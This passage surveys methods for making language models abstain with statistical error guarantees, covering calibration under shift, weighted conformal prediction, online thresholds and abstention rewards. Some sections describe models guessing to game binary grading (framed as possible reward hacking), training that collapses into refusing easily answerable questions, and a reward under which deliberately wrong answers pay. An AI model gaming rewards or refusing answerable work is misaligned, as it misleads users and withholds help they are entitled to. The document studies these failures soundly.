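Chen and colleagues tested whether a filtering threshold calibrated on one model's responses works for another's. They filtered responses from small open models such as Qwen3 4B, setting the threshold with either 50 responses from the same model or the 50 GPT-4 examples that Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled. With the GPT-4 examples, the share of error-free responses could fall below the target, especially at strict targets and on maths problems. Some entailment-based detector scores seemed robust to the change, but filtering with them kept far fewer true claims, and they behaved differently when the researchers switched to Llama 3.2 3B or SmolLM2 360M. People had labelled the GPT-4 examples, while GPT-5 nano labelled the test responses, so the change of labeller may explain part of the gap.

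A second test imitated misleading content. GPT-5 nano rewrote 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each response as plausible false ones, and the researchers kept a rewrite only if the model judged that it might have made that mistake itself. As the proportion of rewritten claims rose, the share of error-free responses dropped sharply below the target. Very strict targets raised that share again, but only by deleting many more true claims.

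Chen and colleagues then added false claims to the calibration responses as well. When a quarter of the claims in new responses were false insertions, calibrating with 10% false insertions still made the filter far too lax. Calibrating with 25% or more brought the error rate back towards the target but left many more responses empty. The detector couldn't distinguish the inserted claims from true ones, so the filter could meet the target only by deleting both. The researchers hadn't tuned the insertions against the detector's scores, and an attacker who did so could cause more damage.

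### Running the same model differently

The guarantee can also fail when the questions and the model stay the same. Operators often quantize a model, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits to save memory. They may also change the temperature, a setting that makes the model's probabilities more or less even. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives one of them a probability of 65% at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5, the same answer gets 78%. A system with a threshold of 75% would now give an answer that it used to withhold, although that answer is no more likely to be correct.

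In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured the effect on eight small models and four tasks with fixed options. Their systems return a set of candidate answers that should include the right one 90% of the time. They tested 12 settings, combining three levels of quantization with four temperatures. The table shows how often the sets included the right answer at 4-bit quantization and temperature 0.5, averaged over the eight models.

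| Task | Calibrated on the same setting | Average over the 11 other settings | Worst other setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard exam questions (MMLU-Pro) | 90.2% | 63.9% | 50.8% |
| Everyday knowledge (CommonsenseQA) | 91.2% | 82.7% | 78.9% |
| Sorting texts by topic (DBpedia) | 90.1% | 86.3% | 82.7% |

On a fourth task, choosing actions for a phone, the average loss was only a few points. On DBpedia the averages for single models ranged from 79.5% to 94.6%, so some models lost a lot and others exceeded the target. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that a change in either temperature or quantization is enough to cause failures. But their averages don't separate the effects of the two, because the mismatched calibrations differ in both.

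One remedy is to calibrate every setting separately and use the strictest resulting cutoff. The guarantee then holds for each setting on the list, even if the operator doesn't know which one is running. In the tests, this restored the target in nearly all cases but produced larger answer sets. Multiple-choice questions need only one answer key for all 12 settings, but with long responses, someone has to label the new claims each setting produces.

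### Moving to another dataset

Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and used them on another. For finding names in text, the thresholds were set on news articles and used on social media posts or Wikipedia text. For answering questions, they were set on trivia and used on questions typed into Google. The error rate among answers exceeded the 10% target in 14 of 16 transfers, and in the other two the system answered almost nothing.

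When the questions changed from news to social media, Qwen2.5 3B got 52% of its answers wrong, almost the same as the 53% it would have got wrong without abstaining. On the Google questions, abstaining reduced the 14-billion-parameter version's error rate from 75% to 44%, so its detector still helped to rank answers, but the old threshold was far too low.

These transfers are a severe test. Without abstention, the models were wrong on 40% to 84% of the new questions, so any method would have to withhold at least 33% to 82% of the answers to reach a 10% error rate. Even on the original data, Kotte could certify almost no thresholds at that target. The result shows that a threshold can fail badly on a new dataset, but it doesn't show how much of the failure comes from the shift and how much from models too weak for the task.

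Milder changes also caused failures. In an earlier run, Kotte calibrated on the first 60% of each dataset, in its original order, and tested on the rest. The fixed thresholds missed the target in 15 of 25 cases. When Kotte made difficult examples up to three times as common, the miss rate rose from 8% to 56%.

### Reweighting the calibration examples

If only the mix of prompts has changed, the operator can give more weight to calibration examples that resemble current use. Tibshirani and colleagues introduced this method, weighted conformal prediction, in 2019. It uses the density ratio r(x), which is how common a prompt x is in use divided by how common it was in calibration. A kind of prompt that has become twice as common has a ratio of 2. For a new prompt x, calibration example i gets the weight

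wᵢ = r(xᵢ) / [r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ) + r(x)].

The new response gets the remaining weight, r(x) divided by the same sum. Its safe threshold is unknown, so the method treats it as higher than all the others. The cut is the lowest safe threshold for which the examples at or below it have a total weight of at least 1 − α.

The proof adapts the rank argument. If the n + 1 examples were exchangeable and we knew their values but not their order, each would have the same probability of being the new one. After the shift, this probability is proportional to the example's density ratio, and the weights are these probabilities.

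Suppose half of the prompts were about obscure people when the operator collected the 19 biographies, and now 80% are. The ratio of the new share to the old is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for obscure people and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for well-known ones. If the new biography is of an obscure person, the ratios sum to 10 × 0.4 + 9 × 1.6 + 1.6 = 20. With a 20% target, the new response and the biographies with safe thresholds above the cut can together account for at most 4 of these 20. The new response accounts for 1.6, and the biography with a safe threshold of 0.93 accounts for another 1.6. Including the next one, at 0.82, would bring the total to 4.8, so the cut is 0.82. Without weights it was 0.63.

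The method requires that, for any given prompt, the joint distribution of the responses, their scores and whether each claim is true has not changed since calibration. Weighting can correct for an increase in questions about obscure people, but not for a new generating model, a new detector or an election that makes old answers false.

The calibration set must also include every kind of prompt that users now send, because weighting cannot make up for missing examples. Kinds that are rare in the calibration set cause a milder version of this problem. Suppose 20 of 1,000 calibration examples concern obscure people, but half of users' prompts now do. Each of those 20 examples then gets a weight of 25, and the effective sample size falls from 1,000 to about 78. The effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of their squares.

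An operator who has calibrated each group separately doesn't need weights when the mix of groups changes, as long as the distribution of prompts within each group stays the same. If the error rate is at most 10% in every group, it is at most 10% in any mixture of them. This is a practical advantage of the group guarantees by Cherian and colleagues and by Noh and colleagues.

In practice nobody knows the density ratio, so people usually estimate it by training a classifier to tell calibration prompts from current ones. If the classifier is trained on equal numbers of both, a prompt that gets an 80% probability of being current has an estimated ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4. In *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that estimating the ratio from raw text is infeasible because there are too many possible prompts. The estimates can also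 be so uneven that the system can't rule out any answer.

### Limits based on distance

Barber and colleagues showed in 2023 that a weaker guarantee survives without exchangeability. The operator chooses the weights before seeing the data, for instance to favor recent examples. If the examples are independent,

error rate ≤ α + 2 × (w₁d₁ + … + wₙdₙ),

where dᵢ measures how far the distribution of example i's safe threshold is from that of the new one. The measure is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap.

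Suppose an operator has labelled 100 responses in each of the past 12 months, and the distance from the present grows by one percentage point for each month back. With equal weights on all 1,200 examples, the average distance is 6.5 points, so the error rate could exceed the target by up to twice that, or 13 points. Using only the last two months lowers this maximum excess to 3 points but leaves 200 examples, so the threshold depends more on chance.

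Lin and colleagues point out that an operator can't estimate the distances without knowing which new answers are right. An operator with enough labels to do that could use them to recalibrate. The result gives a reason to favor recent or similar examples, but it rarely gives an error rate that an operator can promise to users.

### Weighting by the similarity of prompts

Lin and colleagues make the density ratio easier to estimate by turning each prompt into a list of 384 numbers, with similar numbers for texts with similar meanings. They then use a classifier to compare the calibration prompts with a batch of unlabelled prompts from the new setting. They replace each new prompt's weight with the largest weight of any calibration example, which gives one cutoff for the whole batch and stops a single unusual prompt from making the system useless.

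The resulting guarantee has the same form as the distance limit, so it can still fall short of the target by an unknown amount. The shortfall is small if prompts with similar meanings have similar score distributions. This may not be true for factual questions. "Tell me about Marie Curie" and "Tell me about Maria Holm" are both about chemists, but a model is much more likely to make mistakes about Holm.

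Lin and colleagues tested 16 open models on multiple-choice questions from 17 subjects. They calibrated on one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs, aiming for answer sets that included the right answer 90% of the time. With ordinary calibration, every model fell well below 90% on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. The weighted method raised every model's median rate across pairs and left fewer pairs far below the target, with modestly larger answer sets.

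The gains were largest where ordinary calibration had failed most, which Lin and colleagues take as evidence that the method responds to the shift. But a uniformly stricter threshold could produce a similar pattern, because sets that already include the right answer 95% of the time have little room to improve. Comparing the method with such a threshold would help show which explanation is right. The results don't extend directly to long responses, which the researchers leave to future work.

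### Adjusting the threshold during use

Another approach avoids assumptions about the shift and reacts to errors as they happen. Gibbs and Candès introduced it as adaptive conformal inference in 2021. For a system that answers or abstains, a simple version updates the threshold after every question:

new threshold = old threshold + γ(E − α),

where E is 1 if the system gave a wrong answer and 0 if it gave a right one or abstained. With α = 10% and a step size γ of 0.01, each wrong answer raises the threshold by 0.009 and every other question lowers it by 0.001.

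If scores lie between 0 and 1, the threshold can't rise much above 1, because the system then stops answering and makes no more errors. Adding up all the updates over T questions therefore gives

wrong answers as a share of all questions ≤ α + (1 + γ − t₁)/(γT),

where t₁ is the first threshold. Starting from 0.6, the limit is 14.1% after 1,000 questions and 10.4% after 10,000. It holds for any sequence of questions, even one that an attacker chooses.

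The limit applies to wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the system doesn't answer. With a 10% limit, a system that answers 20% of questions could get up to half of those answers wrong. In the worst case, where the model gets every new question wrong, the threshold rises until the system stops answering, falls gradually while it abstains, and rises again after the next error. The system then answers about a tenth of the questions, all of them wrongly.

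An operator could instead update the threshold only after the system answers, to target the error rate among the answers it gives. But then a series of errors can push the threshold above every score. The system stops answering, gets no more feedback and never resumes, even if the questions become easy again. To avoid this, someone has to check a random sample of the withheld answers. Feedback is often missing or one-sided even for answers that users see, because users don't report errors they don't notice.

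An adversary can make a system's first answer wrong, which puts the error rate among answers at 100%. So no system that ever answers can be guaranteed to keep this rate below the target at all times under arbitrary shifts. Kotte presents this as proof that feedback only on the answers a system gives is not enough, but the argument applies equally to a system that later learns the truth about withheld answers, since that system also has to answer before it sees the label.

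Full feedback makes a different guarantee possible. Kotte describes a monitor that tracks, for each threshold, the error rate of all past cases scoring above it, whether or not the system answered them. The monitor lets the system answer only when a confidence limit on that rate is below the target. The system's error rate never exceeded the target in the 16 transfers, but a system that never answers would also meet the target, and the reported answer rates of 65% to 97% come from easier data.

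Kotte also tested online adjustment on these transfers, but the printed formula has the wrong sign. The system answers when a score reaches the threshold, yet the formula lowers the threshold after an error, which makes the system answer more. The experiments may have used the same sign, since one model was wrong on 53% of its answers and withheld only 1% of them. These results are therefore not evidence for or against online adjustment.

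### Certifying a threshold or refusing

A low error rate is of little use if the system rarely answers. In *Certify or Refuse*, Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026) study a method that must certify both a maximum error rate among answers and a minimum answer rate on the new questions. If it can't certify both, it approves no threshold. The method can estimate the answer rate from unlabelled new prompts, but it has to estimate the error rate from old labelled examples, reweighted by the density ratio.

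They prove that this is impossible in general if the operator knows only an upper limit on the ratio. Even when a suitable threshold exists, no valid method can reliably certify it in every case, however much data it has. Roughly speaking, prompts seldom repeat, so the operator can't tell from the data whether the shift favors exactly the prompts that the model gets wrong. Certification becomes possible if the operator can divide prompts into fixed groups within which the ratio is constant. If that assumption is false, the certificate can be wrong, and the operator can't tell from the prompts alone.

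Estimating the ratio makes certification much harder. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified a threshold in 583 with a known ratio and in only 8 with an estimated one. It made no false certifications in either case. In one setting, certifying a threshold in every trial took about 16,000 examples with a known ratio and about a million with an estimated one, although the two versions also differed in other ways. A simpler rule that treated the estimates as exact approved a threshold in all 1,024 settings, but in 662 of them it made false approvals significantly too often.

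Liu and colleagues also calibrated on questions about Wikipedia passages and tried to certify a threshold for questions about news articles. They required an error rate of at most 10% and an answer rate of at least 60%. The method certified no threshold in any of the 1,000 trials with each model, Llama 3 8B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Labels from the news questions later suggested that, at a 10% error rate, Llama could answer only about 5% of them and DeepSeek about 21%. Certifying no threshold was therefore correct, but a method that almost never certifies one would also be correct here. With Llama, the simpler rule approved a threshold in 99.9% of trials, and 27.8% of the answers were wrong.

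*SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tests a less demanding approach on models that choose from a list of options, such as those that route customer messages. The researchers trained a detector score on ordinary data and two practice shifts, and set its threshold with binomial tests. They counted how often the error rate among answers exceeded 10% in nine new situations, with three versions of each model.

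| Rule | Qwen3 0.6B: tests above the target | Answer rate | Qwen3 4B: tests above the target | Answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 15 of 27 | 43% | 5 of 27 | 56% |
| Answer if the conformal set has one option | 14 of 27 | 54% | 9 of 27 | 74% |
| Trained score | 5 of 27 | 38% | 3 of 27 | 56% |
| Trained score, stricter of two thresholds | 3 of 27 | 35% | 2 of 27 | 52% |

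The conformal sets did badly partly because they limit a different error rate. The last row uses the stricter of two thresholds, one from ordinary data and one from the practice shifts. Saeed and colleagues found this rule only after looking at the results, so it needs a new test. At a 5% target, their full system had no violations, but it answered almost nothing. They state that no guarantee is possible for shifts that nobody has seen.

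A better score reduces the damage, but it can't make up for a model that is confidently wrong. When Qwen3 0.6B sorted banking questions into 77 categories or financial news into 20, it got between 30% and 60% wrong even among the 5% of decisions it was most confident in.

### Are the guarantees useful outside the laboratory?

One view is that these guarantees are of little use in open deployment. People can ask a public chatbot anything, and what they ask changes with the news, so no calibration set represents next month's questions. Chen and colleagues conclude that the field needs to rethink factuality guarantees with robustness in mind. The opposing view is that the guarantees can remain useful if the threshold is checked regularly. Saeed and colleagues, for instance, monitor incoming questions and certify a new threshold when labels from a new situation arrive.

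The sceptics' argument doesn't apply when the calibration documents are a random sample of the documents to be summarised. Suppose a company wants a model to summarise all 100,000 documents in its archive. It can label the summaries of a random 1,000, use those labels to set the cut, and filter the rest. The random draw makes the labelled and unlabelled documents exchangeable, whatever they contain, so the guarantee holds in full for another document drawn at random from the archive.

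Recalibration also handles changes the operator makes. Before switching to a new model, detector or temperature, the operator can run the new version on a sample of current prompts, label the results and set a new threshold. This requires labels and time, but no theory of distribution shift. It fails if a supplier changes a hosted model without telling the operator.

Monitoring works for gradual changes in the questions if it includes labels. Suppose an operator checks 100 random answers a week and raises an alarm at 16 or more errors. If the true error rate is 10%, about 4% of weeks produce a false alarm. A week's check has an 87% chance of detecting a jump to 20%, but only about a 22% chance of detecting a rise to 13%. After an alarm, the operator also needs newly labelled answers to support a new threshold. With 160 of them, a single threshold passes an exact binomial test with α and δ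 at 10% if at most 10 are wrong.

Monitoring without labels takes less work but is much less informative. Saeed and colleagues could detect 95% to 99% of changes in how often each option was correct by tracking the model's own choices, but those changes did not make the models less accurate. A question's distance in meaning from familiar ones predicted errors little or no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.54 and 0.50. Monitoring of this kind can therefore raise false alarms and miss real drops in accuracy.

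Monitoring and recalibration are enough when the operator controls the changes, or when the questions change more slowly than people can label answers. They don't protect users from sudden changes. If a system gives 10,000 answers a week and its error rate jumps from 10% to 20%, users get about 1,000 extra wrong answers before the next weekly check. Attackers are even harder to handle because they can study each new threshold and adapt to it. The operator of a public chatbot can report the error rate in a recent random sample, with its date, but can't guarantee that rate for the next user.

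## Training a model to abstain on its own

The methods described so far filter a model's output without changing the model. An operator can also try to get the model to answer "I don't know" when it is likely to be wrong. One way is to state in the prompt that abstaining earns a reward. Another is reinforcement learning, in which the model answers many questions, a program scores the answers, and training makes high-scoring behavior more likely.

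### Turning the reject option into a reward

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t), where t is a confidence target between 0 and 1. If an answer is right with probability p, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t).

Since 1 − t is positive, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining exactly when p is greater than t. This is Chow's rule with an abstention penalty of 1 − t.

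At a target of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3. An answer that is 80% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2, so the model should give it. An answer that is 70% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain. The penalty is 1 for a target of 50% and 9 for a target of 90%.

Like the earlier cut-offs, the target applies to each answer, so a model that followed the rule with exact probabilities would do better than the target on average.

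### Why ordinary grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models don't penalize errors in this way. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this is one reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence.

Their argument starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next word in a large body of text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of little-known people, follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the text appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about a fifth of birthdays wrong, even if the text has no errors.

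Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but the usual grading discourages it. When right answers earn 1 and everything else earns 0, any guess with some chance of being right has a higher expected score than an abstention. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed grade answers only as right or wrong. Developers use benchmark scores to choose data, training methods and models, so this grading favors models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose adding error penalties to existing benchmarks and stating the penalty in each question.

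The arithmetic about grading is hard to dispute, but it is less certain that grading causes much of the problem. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes, without separating the two empirically. If a model can't distinguish its wrong answers from its correct ones, penalizing wrong answers encourages it to abstain but doesn't help it select which questions to abstain on.

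A later version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), acknowledges two further limits. Users rarely state a confidence target, so a model that behaves well under a stated penalty may not do so in ordinary use. The grades of right, wrong and withheld also don't cover hedged answers.

### How leading models do when errors cost points

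The 2026 paper tests four leading models on SimpleQA, the set of hard factual questions described earlier. It also tries a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. The published scores imply these approximate rates when the prompt doesn't mention grading.

| Model | Answer rate | Error rate among answers | Answer rate with the check | Error rate with the check |
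|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 28% | 70% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 93% | 47% | 56% | 25% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 49% | 51% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 67% | 45% | 54% | 37% |

The check also removed some right answers, which lowered the share of all questions answered correctly by 3 to 13 percentage points. A developer who cared only about that share would reject the check. When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every model's score, whatever the penalty.

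Stating the penalty also made the models abstain more, but not enough. Without the check, all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have scored higher by never answering. These scores mean that more than a quarter of their answers were wrong at a penalty of 3, and more than a tenth at a penalty of 9.

Models also did poorly on AA-Omniscience, a benchmark that subtracts a point for each wrong answer. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that at least 33 of slightly more than 36 leading models had negative scores. These results and the SimpleQA ones are for models from 2025, so they don't show how well models from late 2026 abstain.

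### Announcing the reward in the prompt

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to improve abstention without any training. In the prompt, they tell the model that it will score 1 point for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. If p is the probability that an answer is right, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means p must be above 70%. They also ask the model to state its confidence, and they list principles such as telling the truth and not making assumptions without evidence. The table compares this prompt with a plain request for an answer on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts.

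| Model | Answer rate before | Error rate before | Answer rate with I-CALM | Error rate with I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% | 53% | 56% | 36% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 99.9% | 44% | 71% | 32% |
| Llama 3 8B | 96% | 68% | 45% | 52% |

The error rates all fell but stayed above 30%, the maximum for a model that has accurate probabilities and follows the announced rewards.

Only part of the improvement comes from the rewards. When Zong and colleagues removed only the rewards from the prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 76% of the questions and got 43% of those wrong. When they removed only the principles, it answered 68% and got 42% of those wrong.

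The models' answers don't seem to follow the threshold that the rewards imply. In a version without the principles, raising the penalty for a wrong answer from 1 to 100 should have made GPT-5 mini answer only when its confidence was above 99%, but its error rate was 41.8% with the smaller penalty and 42.5% with the larger. Applying an external threshold to GPT-5 mini's stated confidence did slightly better than I-CALM, with 32% errors at the same answer rate, but I-CALM did better on the other two models.

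### Learning when to give several answers

A system that is unsure between two answers can show both instead of abstaining. *Conformalized Abstention Policies* (CAP), by Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues (2025), uses reinforcement learning to train a policy that picks the risk level used in conformal prediction for each input. The risk level determines whether the user gets a single answer, a set of possible answers or an abstention.

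An earlier version of the work, *Learning Conformal Abstention Policies for Adaptive Risk Management* (2025), trains the policy to minimize

(1 − accuracy) + λ₁ × (average set size) + λ₂ × (abstention rate).

A larger λ₁ discourages long lists of answers, and a larger λ₂ discourages abstaining, so the operator still has to decide how bad each outcome is.

Tayebati and colleagues report that their method met its 90% target for including the right answer and improved the AUROC for detecting false statements by up to 22%. As with other sets of candidate answers, the 90% target doesn't limit how many wrong answers are shown. The earlier version also scored each round of training on the test set. A policy tuned this way can do better on those questions than on new ones, so an operator would need to test it on fresh data.

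### Training on abstention rewards

Several methods include abstention in the training reward. TruthRL, an early example, gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. *TIAR* (2026) notes that this fixes the confidence target at 50%, so a user who needs a stricter model has to train another one.

*Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* compares training the model itself to abstain with training a separate detector to check its answers. The table shows results for Qwen3 14B on trivia questions, averaged over targets of 65% and 85%.

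| Method | Answer rate | Error rate among answers |
|---|---|---|
| Original model with the target in the prompt | 79.4% | 42.9% |
| Four versions of reinforcement learning | 27.5% to 46.3% | 22.1% to 31.0% |
| Original model with a calibrated filter | 20.2% | 23.0% |
| Original model with a trained detector | 30.9% | 14.5% |

Reinforcement learning made the model much more cautious, but three of the four versions still scored slightly below a system that never answers. The detector did better and took far less computing time: about 2 hours for three training runs, compared with 24 hours for twelve. The comparison isn't entirely even, because the detector learned from 2,000 questions and reinforcement learning used only 504.

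In earlier attempts to train one model for many targets, the model ignored the target in the prompt. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) traces this to GRPO, a common training algorithm. GRPO samples several responses to a question, subtracts their average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. Suppose half the responses are right and earn 1, and the other half are wrong and incur a penalty. With a penalty of 1, the rewards are 1 and −1, with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. With a penalty of 9, they are 1 and −9, with an average of −4 and a standard deviation of 5. In both cases the adjusted rewards are 1 and −1, so the size of the penalty has no effect on training.

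He and colleagues removed the division and scaled down the rewards for high targets as training went on, so that large penalties would not make training unstable. Averaged over eight benchmarks, raising the target from 10% to 90% lowered their 4-billion-parameter model's answer rate from about 81% to 51% and its error rate among answers from about 32% to 19%. The model had learned to respond to the target, but at 90% its error rate was still nearly twice the 10% allowed. Its accuracy met every target tested on school maths but fell short by an average of 38 percentage points on a checked version of SimpleQA.

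### When training leads to near-total abstention

Penalizing errors can also teach a model to refuse questions that it can answer. Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 1.5B on a mixture of easy and hard questions on which answering everything would lose points on average. Within ten training steps, the model's typical probability of answering a question from a set of 500 easy ones fell from 1.000 to at most 0.008. When the researchers forced the model to answer those questions, it still got 94% to 97% right.

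The hard questions caused the collapse by lowering the model's tendency to answer, even on easy questions. When the researchers removed the reward signal from the hard questions, the model kept answering the easy ones.

Once a model has nearly stopped answering, rewards do little to make it answer again. If it answers with probability s, the effect of the reward on that choice is proportional to s(1 − s), which is 0.25 at s = 0.5 but about 0.001 at s = 0.001. Training usually includes a second term that keeps the model close to its original behavior, but Che and colleagues prove that this term weakens by the same factor. A 7-billion-parameter model recovered, but only after more than 6,000 steps.

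An operator can check for part of this danger before training by calculating whether answering everything would earn more on average than abstaining at the model's current success rate. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) tested a 1.5-billion-parameter model that got 70% of its answers to school maths problems right before training. When answering at that success rate earned more on average than abstaining, no training run made the model abstain on nearly everything. With a 75% target, a wrong answer loses three points for every point a right answer earns, so this model would lose an average of 0.2 points per question by answering everything (0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2).

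Che and colleagues recommend training the model to answer every question and report a confidence r, and applying the abstention threshold only when the model is in use. The reward for the reported confidence is 1 − (Y − r)², where Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the answer is right with probability q, the expected reward is highest at r = q, so overstating or understating confidence lowers it.

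This reward needs a bonus for right answers. At q = 0.3, an honest answer earns 1 − 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.79 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with a reported confidence of 0 earns 1. Adding 2 points for each right answer raises the honest answer's average to 1.39 and leaves the deliberately wrong answer at 1. During training with this bonus, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's answer rate rose from 47% to about 80%, and its accuracy rose from 43% to 69%.

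### Restoring the guarantee after training

None of these training methods guarantees an error rate on new questions. The reward makes abstaining worthwhile at the right confidence level, but the model's confidence can be wrong and training can stop far from the best policy.

A threshold set before training doesn't guarantee the error rate either, because training can change the model's answers, their detector scores and the questions it attempts. The old calibration examples are then no longer exchangeable with the new cases, as when an operator switches to another model.

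The old threshold can fail even if training only makes the model abstain more often, because the extra abstentions can remove mostly right answers, just as a stricter threshold can. For example, if a system gets 14 of 200 answers wrong and the trained model withholds 96 of the right ones and 4 of the wrong ones, 10 of the remaining 100 answers are wrong, so the error rate rises from 7% to 10%.

To restore the guarantee, the operator calibrates the trained model as if it were new.

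1. Finish training, then fix the model, the prompt, the target stated in it and settings such as the temperature.
2. Draw fresh questions from those that users send, leaving out any used in training.
3. Run the whole system on them, including the model's own abstentions, and label the answers it gives.
4. Set the threshold from these labels, using a method that limits the error rate the operator wants to promise.

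Suppose the trained model answers 200 of 400 fresh questions. With α and δ both at 10%, it passes the exact binomial test without a further filter if at most 14 answers are wrong. If 38 are wrong, a rate of 19%, the operator can promise only that the error rate is below about 23%. To promise 10%, the operator has to add a detector and withhold more answers. Zong and colleagues describe such a step for I-CALM, which keeps only answers where the model's stated confidence is above a threshold and limits the error rate among them.

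Testing several versions requires a stricter limit on errors for each. An operator who tries three targets in the prompt on the same 400 questions, and wants to use whichever passes, can divide δ by three. If the model answers 200 questions at each target, each version then passes only if it makes at most 12 errors. An operator who retrains the model after seeing the results needs a new set of labelled questions, because the first set has influenced the model.

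The same steps work for long responses, with the safe threshold of each fresh response in place of single right or wrong answers.
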